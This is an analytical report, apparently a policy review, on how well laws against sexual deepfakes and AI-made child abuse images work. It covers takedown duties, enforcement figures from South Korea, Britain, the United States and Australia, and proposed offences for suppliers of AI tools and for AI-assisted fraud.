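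The 13 interviews also provide slight evidence that legal duties matter. Of the five participants who had been under 18 at the time of the abuse, three were able to stop reporting within about 12 hours and two took months. None of the adults who gave a figure finished in less than several months, one took two to three years, and two were still reporting. The difference may arise because American law treats sexual images of children much more strictly and requires platforms to report them to the authorities once they know about them. But with so few participants, it could also be due to chance.

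Evidence from the wider web shows that a legal duty alone does not ensure quick removal. *A Law of One's Own* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) examined more than 54,000 copyright notices about intimate images, sent over more than a decade and covering over 85 million web addresses. Among the non-commercial requests, the median address took more than 45 days to disappear from its host website, and only 5.39 per cent disappeared within 48 hours. The same copyright law applied in the test on X, but the sites victims reported most often in this study were small ones, which may have no staff to read a notice or no fear of a lawsuit.

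Google dropped more than half of these addresses from its search results within 48 hours, over nine times the share that the hosts deleted. Removing an image from search leaves it online but may ease one fear. Techdirt's *Hey Platforms*, an opinion article by a researcher on AI-generated abuse images, describes victims who worry that the pictures will appear whenever an employer or a new partner looks them up. A regulator can also reach a few search engines much more easily than thousands of small hosts.

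### The 48-hour rule

In the United States, the Take It Down Act of May 2025 created a criminal offence and a removal duty specifically for intimate images. Since 19 May 2026, platforms have had to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person depicted or an authorised agent, and make reasonable efforts to find and remove known identical copies. The rule covers sexual deepfakes as well as photographs. It applies to public sites and apps that mainly host user posts and to sites that regularly publish such images, but not to email services or internet providers.

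The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, enforces the duty. Hindi (2026), in *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online*, puts the penalty at $53,088 per violation. This gives requests to remove nudity the kind of legal backing that copyright notices already had, which the test on X suggested was missing.

Most large platforms had set up a way to report deepfake nudes by the deadline. Indicator's *Tech platforms are now required by US law to remove deepfake nudes* describes three checks of 16 platforms in the week before the duty began. All but Apple's App Store had some way to report a deepfake nude, and X had added an option that named the Act. The quality of these routes varied, and Bluesky did not seem to offer one to people without an account. Having a form also does not ensure that images are removed. X had one in 2024 and acted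 on none of the 25 reports that researchers sent through it.

No platform seems to have published figures on how it has met the duty, and the Act does not require platforms to do so. No one seems to have repeated the 2024 test since the rule took effect. Techdirt asks platforms to publish the number of requests, the share they accept, the average time to removal and the number of images they later restore. The first three would show whether victims are getting what the Act promises, and the last would give some idea of how many images platforms remove by mistake.

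Enforcement also depends on victims. In *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), published in September, the FTC asks people to complain on a dedicated website if a platform has not acted after 48 hours. The agency therefore learns of a missed deadline only if the victim finds the image, makes a valid request, checks two days later and complains to the FTC. Cases can drop out at each step, as they do between an offence and a conviction. Someone who has just given up on a platform may not want to start again with a government agency.

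The 48-hour deadline may also be too late to stop the first wave of viewers. Li and colleagues cite research showing that online posts tend to peak within 30 hours, and the clock starts only when the victim makes a request. If a victim finds and reports a picture two days after it was posted, the platform can leave it up for four days in total and still meet the deadline. The rule should do more against the lasting harm that victims describe, because it can stop people rediscovering the picture months or years later.

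Harlan and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that an amendment to Britain's Crime and Policing Bill would set the same 48-hour limit. Britain would then have a removal duty alongside offences with a charge rate below 5 per cent.

### Images that platforms remove by mistake

Critics of the Take It Down Act mainly object that it may lead platforms to remove lawful content too. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy researcher at Stanford University, told Indicator that the short deadline, the large fines and the protection for platforms that delete lawful content in good faith all push platforms towards removing everything. She worries most about transgender people, sex workers who post consensual images, and political speech. President Trump has told Congress that he intends to use the law himself.

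Becker's reasoning about expected penalties illustrates the objection. Suppose, for illustration, that the FTC penalises one missed deadline in a hundred. A platform that leaves up an image then faces an expected penalty of about $531 if the request was valid, or about $53 if it thinks the request has only a 10 per cent chance of being valid. Deleting the image costs the platform almost nothing, because the Act protects it from claims over the deletion. The platform has the same incentive to delete at any enforcement rate that is not close to zero.

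A site that the FTC cannot reach faces almost no expected penalty, so it has almost no incentive to comply. The rule could therefore lead large platforms to delete too much while the small sites that cause victims the most trouble ignore it. Indicator also reports that many deepfake nudes circulate in private groups, through disappearing messages that victims never see and so cannot report.

Copyright law creates similar incentives, but it lets users send a counter-notice to have their material restored, and someone who knowingly makes a false claim can be liable for damages. The Take It Down Act has neither safeguard. The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which runs the American helpline for victims and has campaigned for laws against the abuse, also warns that the Act is open to false and malicious complaints. This gives the objection more weight, because the group has every reason to want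 a removal duty that works.

Supporters have several replies. Meta says it had been complying for several months before the deadline, which suggests that the duty is workable for a company of its size. Techdirt shares most of the critics' concerns but accepts that the duty could do a lot of good. In *Empowering Speech by Moderating It*, Citron and Penney (2024) answer a broader version of the complaint, which the American Civil Liberties Union had made against criminal laws on intimate images. They argue that those laws exempt matters of legitimate public interest, and that fighting abuse frees its victims to speak.

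That last reply is reasonable for the offences but does not fully answer the objection to the removal duty. A court has time to hear both sides before deciding whether a defendant broke a criminal law, while a moderator with thousands of requests has two days. Wrongly removing a post and wrongly leaving one up also differ in seriousness, since a sex worker who loses a lawful post may lose income, while a victim whose picture stays up may suffer for years. Some wrongful removals would be acceptable in a working system, but how many depends on the share of requests that are false, which only the platforms know. A right of appeal and a penalty for knowingly false requests would reduce wrongful removals without making victims wait longer.

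### Who has to look for the copies

Li Qiwei, the lead researcher on the X test, told Hindi that the Act still leaves victims to search for their own images, document them, report them and start again when a picture reappears elsewhere. In the X test, reporting a picture did not lead X to remove a second copy, even when the same account had posted both. The Act requires platforms to look for identical copies, which should help within each platform, but it does not require them to tell other platforms.

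Other countries have given more of this work to public bodies. Australia's eSafety Commissioner can order a platform, or the person who posted an intimate image, to remove it, normally within 24 hours, and can seek civil penalties from those who refuse. Since 2018 South Korea has funded a support centre that looks for copies on victims' behalf and asks websites to delete them. Rackley and colleagues found that changing the law was essential but not enough, and recommended a similar organisation for the UK, funded by government and the technology industry. A public body can spare victims from looking at the images again, but its powers are also weak against a foreign site that ignores it.

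It would be more useful to know how long an image stays online after the victim first asks for help, and how often it comes back, than how many images such a body gets deleted. The number of deletions would be no better a measure of falling harm than the number of convictions.

Matching software does some of the searching that people would otherwise have to do. StopNCII, a free service run by a British charity, turns a victim's picture into a hash, a string of characters that works like a fingerprint. Participating platforms use the hash to recognise and block copies. According to the UK Safer Internet Centre's *StopNCII.org Being Used to Protect 2,000,000 Images Online* (2025), the service was protecting two million images in November 2025, 97 per cent more than a year earlier. These are images that victims have registered, and the figure does not show how many uploads platforms have blocked.

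Hashes can also stop a picture before anyone sees it, which a 48-hour deadline cannot do. However, they work only on platforms that take part, and editing a picture can defeat the match. They are weaker still against sexual deepfakes, because someone can evade a block by using an AI tool to make a new image of the same person, which will not match the old hash.

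## First results of offences written for AI-made sexual images

A person with an AI tool can make a new sexual deepfake faster than a platform can block the old one, so several countries now punish people who make, keep or publish such images. South Korea has by far the most cases. The United States and Australia have each passed a first sentence under a new federal law. British police have struggled to identify who made the images.

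### South Korea's crackdown

South Korea first made sexual deepfakes a specific crime in 2020, but prosecutors had to prove that the maker intended to distribute them. In August 2024 the public learned that members of Telegram chat rooms were sharing sexual deepfakes of people they knew, and police began a crackdown. The law changed that October. *Cheap AI tools fuel teen-driven rise in deepfake sex crimes* (Moon, 2025) explains that prosecutors no longer have to prove intent to distribute, and that possessing or viewing the images is now a crime. *Criminal Justice (Sentencing etc) Bill* (Bailie, 2026), a briefing for the Northern Ireland Assembly, gives South Korea's maximum sentences as seven years for making a sexual deepfake and three years for possessing, buying, saving or watching one.

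In the year to October 2025, police identified 1,827 deepfake offences and solved 1,462 of them. They arrested 1,438 people but held only 72 (5 per cent) in custody, so an "arrest" here mostly means that officers identified and booked a suspect.

The Korean solved rate of 80 per cent and the English charge rate of 4.8 per cent for image offences measure different steps. It is fairer to compare the solved rate with the share of English cases in which police had identified a suspect, which was at least 61 per cent. The Korean police figures only go as far as arrest, so they don't show how many of the 1,438 people prosecutors charged or courts convicted.

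Even so, South Korea is the place where an AI offence should have had the best chance of deterring people. If Korean victims report 20 per cent of offences, the share assumed earlier for England, someone who makes a sexual deepfake has about a 16 per cent chance of being identified (0.20 × 0.80). The true figure is probably lower, because many victims never learn that a fake exists, but it would still be high for an online crime. The evidence that certainty deters is mostly about the chance of being caught.

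### Why the Korean counts differ

Korean police and newspapers have published many counts of sexual deepfake offences, and some appear to contradict each other.

| Period | Offences | What the figure seems to cover |
|---|---|---|
| All of 2024 | 565 | A separate series that begins with 32 offences in 2020 |
| About three months of late 2024 | 649 | Reports to police during the first crackdown |
| November 2024 to October 2025 | 1,553 | The deepfake heading in the police operation |
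| November 2024 to October 2025 | 1,827 | A broader legal category |
| January to October 2025 | 1,603 | Police count, apparently on a broad basis |
| 17 November 2025 to October 2026 | 1,168 | The deepfake heading in the next operation |
| January to October 2026 | 1,176 | Police count for the same months as the 1,603 |

The figure of 565 comes from 이데일리's *가짜라 피해 없다?* (2026), a Korean news article about preventing reoffending. It must measure something other than police reports, because police received more than 565 reports in the first crackdown alone. The growth from 32 is also misleading, because the offence was new in 2020.

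The Asia Business Daily's *4 out of 5 Suspects in 'Deepfake Sexual Crime' Are Teenagers* gives the 649 cases as the total for January to November 2024, but also says that police received 1.85 reports a day before the crackdown began and 6.98 a day afterwards. At 6.98 a day, 649 reports would take 93 days, so the figure almost certainly covers only the crackdown. Reports rose nearly fourfold in a few weeks, before the new law could have done much. Abuse is unlikely to have grown that fast. The scandal and the police campaign probably led more victims to come forward, some of them about older images.

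The two counts for the year to October 2025 differ by 274. Moon says that South Korea takes a broad view of deepfake crime, including child exploitation cases in which offenders used AI to deceive or blackmail victims. In one case, four teenagers made victims film real videos by falsely telling them that fake ones of them were already circulating. The Korea Herald adds that police counted deepfakes of minors both as deepfakes and as child sexual exploitation material. Either practice could produce two different totals.

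The latest figures come from the Korean journalist 김 (2026), in *아동 성착취물 2000개가 PC 안에…경찰, 사이버성폭력 사범 3430명 무더기 검거*. Police counted 1,176 deepfake offences in ten months of 2026 but 1,168 in a period of eleven and a half months that includes those ten. Both figures can be correct only if they count different things. The 2025 figures have the same problem, because the ten-month figure of 1,603 is higher than one of the figures for the full year.

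The only two figures that can be safely compared are the police counts for January to October, which fell by just under 27 per cent, from 1,603 offences in 2025 to 1,176 in 2026. The deepfake totals from the two operations also suggest a fall, from 1,553 to 1,168, but the second operation was sixteen days shorter and may have classified images of minors differently. The second operation's four categories add up to its total of 4,411 offences, so no case was counted twice.

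Counts of suspects cause similar problems. *경찰, 사이버성폭력 1506명 검거...10대 절반 차지* (박, 2026) reports 1,506 suspects for all cybersex crimes, against 3,557 in the previous operation. The 1,506 covers only the first six months, and the full operation ended with 3,430. *경찰, '딥페이크 탐지' 기술 활용 419명 검거·17명 구속* (조, 2026) reports 419 deepfake suspects from January to July 2026, but police caught these suspects with the help of detection software, so the figure cannot be compared with the previous year's 1,438.

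### Did the abuse fall in 2026?

Korean police credit the fall in recorded deepfake offences to heavier punishment and the wider government response. One good argument for their view is that they were searching harder at the time. They ran 879 undercover investigations into cybersex crimes during the latest operation, about 243 per cent more than the year before. More searching usually finds more offences, so the lower count is more convincing than it would be if police had searched less.

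A burst of reports that then faded would produce the same figures. After the scandal of August 2024, schools and newspapers discussed the subject widely, and victims had years of unreported images to tell police about. Some of the 1,603 offences of early 2025 may come from that backlog. Recorded offences fell from about 5.3 a day in the first ten months of 2025 to 3.9 a day in the same months of 2026. The 2026 rate is still twice the rate of reports before the crackdown, but the law has since widened and the two figures may not measure the same thing.

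Recorded cybersex crime of all kinds in Korea barely changed, from 4,413 offences in one police operation to 4,411 in the next, because illegal filming rose from 857 to 1,115 as deepfake offences fell. The rise in illegal filming could be due to chance, a change in how officers classify cases, or offenders using cameras instead of AI, and the police totals are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

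The number of deepfake videos seems to be rising. The Korea Herald's *No. of deepfake sex videos up for review exceeds last year's figure* (2026) reports that the country's media regulator had received more than 17,000 by August 2026, more than in all of 2025. This is consistent with the police count, because one offender can make hundreds of videos. Moon describes a 15-year-old boy who made 590 deepfake videos of female celebrities and distributed them through three Telegram channels with more than 800 users. Twenty-nine people making that many each would account for all 17,000. The regulator's caseload also depends on how hard people look for such videos and how often others repost them.

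Jung (2026), in *Digital sex crimes against minors in Korea rise nearly 30-fold*, reports that 3,052 victims aged 19 or younger went to the national victim centre in 2025, the first annual total above 3,000. This figure isn't evidence against the fall in recorded deepfakes either, because it includes every kind of digital sex crime and covers a period that ended before the fall began.

The fall in recorded crime in Korea is the best sign so far that a heavily enforced AI offence might reduce abuse. But it covers only one year and followed an exceptional peak, and there is no comparison country or survey of victims.

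### Teenage suspects and foreign platforms

Most of the Korean suspects are teenagers. In the 2024 figures, 463 of 573 deepfake suspects (80.8 per cent) were teenagers, including 94 aged 10 to 13. The teenage share fell to 61.8 per cent (895 people) in the operation to October 2025 and 59 per cent in the one after it. The number of teenage suspects still nearly doubled between the first two counts, though these cover periods of different length. The share may have fallen because the police were reaching more adults.

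Police arrested a man in his twenties who had advertised on social media that he would turn pictures of acquaintances into sexual videos. They also arrested 112 of his customers, all male, who had sent him pictures of their victims. The new offences probably helped police pursue the customers. Under the old law, prosecutors would probably have had to treat each customer as an accomplice and prove an intent to distribute, but buying or keeping such a video is now an offence in itself.

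Korean law does not punish children under 14 as criminals, so the maximum sentence of seven years does not apply to them. In July 2026 police in Gyeonggi province dealt with eight boys who had made and shared deepfakes of ten girls at their middle school. According to 서울신문's *같은 학교 여학생 사진으로 음란물 제작…중학생 8명 송치* (2026), police sent four of the boys to prosecutors and the four under 14 to the juvenile court.

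Many young suspects also say they did not know how serious the offence was. The Korea Times' *As deepfake sex crimes surge, Korea's response struggles to keep pace* quotes Cho Seung-no, who leads a cybercrime team in the Seoul police, as saying that many seemed to treat the images as entertainment to share among friends. Speakers at the legal forum that 이데일리 covered said offenders need to unlearn the belief that a fake image harms nobody. Suspects have an obvious reason to claim ignorance. But if even half of them are telling the truth, the age group most likely to offend had not learned how serious the offence was, despite a national scandal and a new law, as Nadler's work on people's knowledge of criminal law would predict.

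Being caught once does not always stop people who do know the law. In October 2026 police detained a serving officer in Seoul for making sexual deepfakes of people he knew and distributing them on Telegram. 이데일리's *지인들 알몸 합성해 뿌린 '그놈'…잡고 보니 동대문서 경찰* (2026) reports that prosecutors had earlier suspended a prosecution against him for the same kind of offence, and that the police had hired him anyway. He carried on until undercover investigators caught him. This is a single case, but it is some evidence against the idea that arrest alone deters.

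Investigators depend on foreign companies for evidence. Korean police sent 26,697 requests for data to foreign messaging services and platforms and got answers to about 15,466, or 58 per cent. The 80 per cent solved rate suggests that officers can often solve cases without an answer, perhaps because a classmate or former partner is an obvious suspect. Operators who do not know their victims personally are harder to find. In 2023 the Council of Europe invited South Korea to join the Budapest Convention, but the country has still not done so. Cho wants it to join, and the study by Hui and colleagues supports joining.

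### What the Take It Down Act added to a 15-year sentence

The criminal part of the American Take It Down Act took effect when the Act became law, a year before the removal duty. According to a U.S. Department of Justice press release, *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women*, it is a federal crime to publish a "digital forgery" that appears to show an identifiable adult in a sexually explicit way if the person did not consent, the picture is not a matter of public concern, and the publisher intends or causes harm. Because causing harm is enough, a defendant who says he was only joking can still be guilty.

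James Strahler of Ohio was the first person convicted under the Act. 404 Media's *First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* reports that he received 15 years in prison. He had made more than 700 images, some of real victims, and posted them to a website dedicated to child sexual abuse. Some showed boys from his community in sexual acts with their mothers and grandmothers. Investigators flagged another 2,400 images and videos on his phone.

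Most of Strahler's 15-year prison sentence rests on older law, so it is not the penalty for publishing a sexual deepfake. He pleaded guilty to cyberstalking, producing obscene images of child sexual abuse, and publishing digital forgeries, according to Michigan Public's *Law enforcement is trying to combat abusive AI*. Only the last offence was new. Bailie gives its maximum as two years for images of adults, while the offence of producing obscene images of children, which dates from 2003, carries up to 20. Even if two of his 15 years came from a forgery count, the other 13 came from the older offences.

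Police learned of him because one of his adult victims reported threatening and harassing messages, not because of the Act. The report was already enough for a cyberstalking investigation, and the search of his phone revealed the other victims and the extent of his use of AI. Prosecutors could probably have obtained much the same result without the Act.

The new offence still allowed a conviction for the faked pictures of adult women themselves, which older law would have treated as part of the harassment. That matters to victims who want the harm recognised, as many did in interviews with Rackley and colleagues. The offence would make a larger practical difference against someone who publishes one forged picture of a colleague and never contacts her. Before 2025 federal prosecutors would have had little to charge him with, because a single post is not stalking and the picture is not of a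 child, though some states had laws of their own.

The publicity may itself deter potential offenders if they overestimate the penalty, as Swedish file sharers briefly seem to have overestimated their risk of being caught. No one has measured whether it has done so.

### A seizure that depended on the new offence

The Act's clearest contribution came in June 2026, when American authorities seized two domains, CFAKE.com and SOCFAKE.com. The sites had published hundreds of thousands of sexual deepfakes of famous women, including heads of state, legislators, journalists and athletes, and visitors could browse by tags such as "rape" and "slave". To issue the warrant, a federal judge had to find probable cause that someone was using the domains to commit the federal crime the Act created in 2025. The U.S. Department of Justice calls this the first domain seizure under the Act.

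Italian police had told the Americans about the site. The Americans gathered evidence and passed it to France through the Budapest Convention, and French investigators opened their own case. On 10 June they arrested a suspect in Nice on French charges and seized cryptocurrency. The new offence gave investigators a lawful reason to collect evidence and take the site offline, and the Convention let them share the evidence. Neither depended on a long prison sentence. French law was just as necessary, because the United States could not have arrested anyone in Nice.

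It is unclear how much harm the seizure prevented. The images are no longer available on those two sites, which helps the women they show. But visitors may have copied them, and the department has published no figures on where the sites' users went. Seized booter sites often returned within days under a new name, though an operator under arrest is less able to do that than one who has lost only a domain.

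Kolina Koltai, a researcher at the investigative group Bellingcat, told Michigan Public that when her group's work gets a site closed, many other services are willing to replace it. Some operators buy several domains in advance to stay online. She was describing the sites and apps that make the images, which matter more for new abuse than an archive of celebrity fakes does. She says a convincing image can cost a dollar or less. Strahler used dozens of AI platforms and more than 100 models, so closing one of those platforms would hardly have slowed him.

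### Cases in England and Australia

England and Wales go further than American federal law by punishing people who make a sexual deepfake even if they never share it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made it an offence to intentionally create an intimate image of another person, or to ask someone else to create one, without the consent of the person depicted or a reasonable belief that they consented. As with the basic sharing offence of 2024, prosecutors do not have to prove a motive. Only magistrates' courts, which deal with less serious crimes, can try these cases.

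Removing the need to prove motive does not help if police cannot find a suspect. Grok, the chatbot built into X, drew complaints because people used it to make sexual images of women. In October 2026, IBTimes UK's *The Law Caught Up With AI Deepfakes* reported that several police investigations into such images had stalled because officers could not identify suspects, obtain information from X or pursue people abroad. The article, a contributor's summary of earlier reporting, does not give the total number of cases, so it cannot show what share fail this way.

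Police can name the suspect in most recorded image offences, but when a stranger sends a request to a chatbot from an anonymous account, the company may hold the only evidence of his identity. Britain and the United States both belong to the Budapest Convention, yet the investigations stalled. Joining would therefore be a start for South Korea, but it would not guarantee quick answers.

The creation offence might at least make it possible to count sexual deepfakes in Britain, if police forces record it separately. The count would start from zero, as the counts for the 2024 offences did, and would leave out deepfakes that police record as sharing offences.

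In October 2026, William Hamish Yeates became the first person sentenced under Australia's federal deepfake law, for using AI to make sexual images of a teenage girl and distributing them. According to IBTimes UK's *Australian Man Who Made Deepfake Porn of Teenage Girl Avoids Jail* (2026), the court sentenced him to two years and three months in prison but released him immediately on a three-year recognisance order, under which he could be jailed if he breaks his promise of good behaviour. The judge found that he had no malicious motive.

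Yeates might not have been convicted under a law that required proof of intent to cause distress. Instead, he has a conviction and a suspended prison sentence, and the girl has a court's finding that he committed a crime against her.

The maximum sentences that Bailie lists vary a great deal.

| Jurisdiction | Conduct | Maximum prison term |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Making a sexual deepfake | 7 years |
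| South Korea | Possessing, buying, saving or watching one | 3 years |
| Australia (federal) | Transmitting one | 6 years, or 7 if the offender also made or altered it |
| United States (federal) | Publishing or threatening to publish one | 2 years |
| Canada | Distributing one | 10 years |
| Netherlands | Making or possessing one | 1 year |

These maximum sentences predict little about the outcomes of the first cases. The longest sentence came from the country with a two-year maximum, because the defendant had also committed other crimes, while a man who faced up to seven years in Australia left court free. South Korea stands out more for the number of suspects its police have found than for its maximum sentences.

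### Counts of AI-made child abuse images

AI-made sexual images of children were already illegal in many countries before the recent laws, and the counts of them are rising fast. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British organisation that finds such material and gets it removed, assessed 6,310 AI-made images that met the legal definition of child sexual abuse in the first half of 2026, compared with about 4,500 in the whole of 2025. bdnews24.com's *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026* (2026) reports these figures as a 40 per cent increase, but because the new figure covers only six months, the monthly rate has nearly tripled.

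American figures have grown even more. Childlight, a research institute that studies child sexual exploitation, found that AI-linked reports to the main US tip line rose from 4,700 to more than 400,000, according to IBTimes UK's *AI-Linked Child Sexual Abuse Reports Explode by More Than 8,400%* (2026). Childlight warns that limited data and gaps in the law hide the true scale.

These numbers do not prove that the laws have failed. If criminal law had prevented half of the AI-made images that would otherwise have appeared in the first half of 2026, the Foundation would still have found 6,310, a record, instead of about 12,600. The tools became cheaper, better and easier to use over the same period, so nobody knows what would have happened without the laws.

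The counts also depend on how images are found and reported. The Foundation's analysts can assess only the images that they find or that people report to them, and a single forum can add thousands. The American tip line receives most of its reports from technology companies. If one large company starts scanning for AI-made images, or starts marking its reports as AI-linked, the total can jump even if no more images are being made. A fall in either figure would not prove that a law had worked, since a company might have stopped scanning or offenders might have moved to encrypted services.

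Neither figure counts offenders or victims. One person with an image generator can produce more pictures in an afternoon than the Foundation assessed in six months, so a law that deterred nine casual users out of ten might hardly change the number of images if the tenth made most of them. Britain has targeted the source of the images by making it illegal to adapt or distribute AI models designed to produce abuse material, with a maximum sentence of five years. The Foundation says this is not enough and wants binding rules requiring companies to build systems that cannot produce such images.

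The best clue to the number of victims comes from Report Remove, a British service that lets children ask for sexual images of themselves to be blocked. By early October 2026, it had received more reports about faked or manipulated images than in all of 2025. Each report comes from a child who says a particular image exists, so the figure is harder to inflate than a count of files. The increase may partly reflect more children hearing of the service, as happened with the adult helpline, and children who never see the fakes cannot report them.

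## Proposed AI offences and the signs that one will reduce harm

The first people sentenced under laws on sexual deepfakes had made and published the images themselves. Legislatures are now extending the criminal law to people who supply the tools, people who use AI to commit older crimes, political campaigners and developers who train chatbots. Most of these offences are too new for anyone to have studied their effects. The best guide to how they will work is the record of similar older laws, though some are much more similar than others.

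| What the law or bill punishes | Example | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Making an image | England and Wales, creation offence of 2025 | In force since 6 February 2026 |
| Supplying the tool | England and Wales, nudification tools | In force since 29 June 2026 |
| Supplying or possessing the tool | UK, child abuse image generators | Passed, but with no start date in July 2026 |
| Using AI to commit fraud | US, AI Fraud Deterrence Act | Still in committee in June 2026 |
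| Using AI to commit any crime | Italy, Law 132 of 2025 | In force since 10 October 2025 |
| Deceptive election media | Texas, election deepfake offence | Enacted in 2019 |
| Training a chatbot to do harm | Tennessee, Senate Bill 1493 | Enacted in May 2026 as a study, without the offence |

### Making or keeping an image

The English creation offence took effect on 6 February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Intimate image-related offences in Data (Use and Access) Act enter into force*. The UK government has not gone as far as South Korea, which also punishes people who keep or watch sexual deepfakes. In May 2025 it rejected proposals to criminalise possessing intimate images shared without consent and to extend the time limits for prosecution, according to the End Violence Against Women Coalition's *Government's refusal to act on image-based sexual abuse a devastating letdown*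 (2025). Time limits matter because a victim may not learn of an image until long after someone made it. Bailie reports that Northern Ireland's justice minister plans to add offences of creating, requesting and sharing sexual deepfakes to a sentencing bill.

The closest tested cases are the Korean law and the English sharing offence, and their results differ. Recorded deepfake offences in Korea fell by about a quarter in a year of heavy enforcement, while English police charge a suspect in fewer than one in twenty image offences they record. The creation offence will probably follow the English pattern, because it depends on the same police forces. #NotYourPorn found that several forces had brought only one charge in 2025 under section 66B, the provision that contains the sharing offences. Victims are also less likely to notice that someone has made an image than that someone has shared one.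 I expect most charges to come from phones that police have seized for some other reason.

The offence will therefore probably be used rarely. Its effect on behaviour is much harder to predict. Many teenagers may stop making fakes if they learn that making one is a crime in itself, but nobody has tested this.

The Korean comparison does not hold when a stranger makes the image, as in the stalled British investigations into Grok. IBTimes UK's *Grok Deepfake Victims Left Without Justice* (2026) reports that victims in those cases, including the broadcaster Jess Davies, said X did not answer their requests. By contrast, IBTimes UK's *xAI Sues Grok User Already Charged with CSAM* (2026) describes an American case in which a man was accused of using Grok to make sexual images of children. Reports to the authorities helped start the criminal investigation, even though xAI, the company behind Grok,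 says he had used fake accounts.

The American duty to report sexual images of children does not extend to images of adults. That difference may explain better than the wording of either country's offence why one user faces charges and others have not been identified. But a handful of cases from different countries cannot settle the point.

### Supplying the tool

A tool offence targets a smaller group, the people who make or supply the tool. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it a crime to make, adapt, supply or offer to supply a generator of fake intimate images, which may be a program, a file or an online service. The maximum sentence is three years. Prosecutors need to prove only that a reasonable person would think the supplier was providing the generator to make such images, not what the supplier intended. Suppliers have a defence if they prove that they took all reasonable steps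 to stop people making images without consent. Directors and managers are personally liable if they agreed to or connived in the offence.

These terms give a company with an office and a bank account good reason to add safeguards, but give an anonymous operator abroad very little. The nearest evidence is the campaign against booters, in which closing many sites at once reduced attacks for a few weeks at most. The nearest evidence on displacement comes from American age-check laws for pornography sites, where four fifths of the affected use continued. Prosecutions of suppliers will therefore probably be rare. The number of nudification apps in mainstream app stores should fall, but many users will move to foreign sites.

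The offence could also work without prosecutions. It exempts an internet host that unknowingly stores a tool for a user, but only if the host promptly removes the tool or blocks access once it knows what the tool is. A police letter would tell the host what it is storing, and the host would then have to act promptly to keep the exemption. If hosts react to police letters as X did to copyright notices, the offence could close many services quickly, though a host with no British business may ignore the letter.

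Supply may be more concentrated than the number of apps suggests. Tom's Guide's *Researchers tracked 821 deepfake attacks* reports that researchers linked most of those attacks to Grok. Pictures posted publicly on X are easier to find than those made in a private app, so Grok's true share is probably smaller. Still, changing one large service can stop many people at once, which prosecuting a single user cannot.

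It is unclear whether the offence covers a general-purpose chatbot. People use Grok for many things, and a court would have to decide whether a reasonable person would think xAI supplied it as a generator of intimate images. Regulators may not need that ruling, because the Act also requires AI chatbots to protect users from illegal content, according to UKTN's *New law cracks down on misogynistic abuse online* (2026).

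The booter comparison fails for tools that run on a home computer. A booter's customer has to go back to the seller for every attack, but someone who has downloaded an image model can keep using it after the police close the site it came from. Suppose 90 out of 100 users rely on online apps and each make two pictures of people they know, while the other ten run a model at home and each make 100 pictures of celebrities. Closing every app would remove 180 of the 1,180 pictures, or 15 per cent, but would protect all the private individuals. The size of that success depends on whether one counts pictures or people, and on how many app users then learn to run a model themselves.

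The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* treats tools for making child abuse images more severely than nudification tools. Possessing a tool for making child abuse images is a crime, while possessing a nudification tool is not, and the maximum sentence is five years. The offence will apply throughout the UK, according to the government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet*.

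The possession offence fills a narrow gap. The Crown Prosecution Service lists existing offences of possessing indecent photographs of children, prohibited images that include computer-generated ones, and manuals on abusing children. Someone who has used a generator will usually have its output, and police can already charge him for that. American prosecutors recently accused a 23-year-old man of using an app to alter hundreds of photographs, including pictures of minors, and charged him over the resulting images, according to Tech Times UK's *Washington Man Allegedly Used AI to Turn Hundreds of Children's Public Photos* (2026). The British offence adds most to existing law in cases against people who build and trade the tools but keep no images.

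### Longer sentences for using AI

Some bills leave the definition of a crime alone and raise the penalty if the offender used AI. U.S. Congress' *AI Fraud Deterrence Act* (2025) does this for mail, wire and bank fraud and money laundering. It would raise the top fines to between $1 million and $2 million, with prison terms of up to 20 or 30 years for offenders who used AI, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *New legislation targets scammers that use AI to deceive* (2025). Federal law already allows up to 30 years for bank fraud and 20 for the others, so the longest sentences would hardly change.

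PolicySoup's *H.R. 6306 (119th) Bill Overview* showed the bill still in a House committee in June 2026. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January unless both houses pass it first.

The closest tested case is Richmond, Virginia, where the threat of much longer federal sentences for gun crimes had no apparent deterrent effect. Like proposals for longer sentences when offenders use AI, that law punished an existing crime more heavily because of the tool used. If one AI scam in a thousand led to prison, raising the usual sentence from four years to six would raise the expected prison time per scam only from about 1.5 to 2.2 days.

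I am more confident in this prediction than in any other here, because the general evidence on severity also supports it and many scammers work abroad, out of reach of American police.

Some displacement would be welcome here. If AI lets one person cheat many more victims than a telephone does, a longer sentence that persuaded scammers to go back to human callers would reduce harm. But scammers would have to know about the extra penalty and believe that investigators could prove they had used AI. As ordinary software comes to include AI, nearly every fraudulent email will qualify for the heavier sentence, and the distinction will lose its meaning.

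The rival AI Fraud Accountability Act has a more promising design. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) says it would ban digital impersonation of real or imaginary people, and still listed it as pending in August. The maximum sentence is only three years, but the Federal Trade Commission could also enforce the ban, according to LegisLetter's *H.R. 7786*. Prosecutors who can prove wire fraud will prefer the charge with the longer sentence, as they often do in hacking cases, so the useful part of the bill is probably the commission's power to act against companies.

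Italy has combined a new deepfake offence with higher penalties for other crimes involving AI. Law 132 took effect on 10 October 2025, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Italy Adopts the First National AI Law in Europe* (2025). Anyone who causes unjust harm by spreading a misleading deepfake without the consent of the person it depicts faces one to five years in prison. The European Audiovisual Observatory says the law also makes AI an aggravating circumstance for other crimes, for example if the offender used it as an insidious means.

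The deepfake offence filled a gap, because Italy's earlier law on intimate images did not cover fakes of adults, as Il Sole 24 Ore's *From today operational crime deep fake* reports. However, Italian prosecutors generally need a complaint from the victim before they can act, and many English image cases already end when the victim withdraws. The aggravating circumstance is open to the same doubts as the American bill. Bokszczanin-Gołaś, in *Italian Law No. 132/2025 as the First National Implementation Act*, finds serious structural weaknesses in the law as a whole, but criticises its dependence on the EU's AI Act more than its crimes.

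### Deceptive election media

In 2019, Texas made it a crime to create a deepfake video meant to injure a candidate or influence an election and have it published within 30 days of the vote. The maximum sentence is a year in jail. I know of no prominent prosecution under it. More than twenty other states have since passed rules on deceptive election media, many of which require a label instead of punishing anyone.

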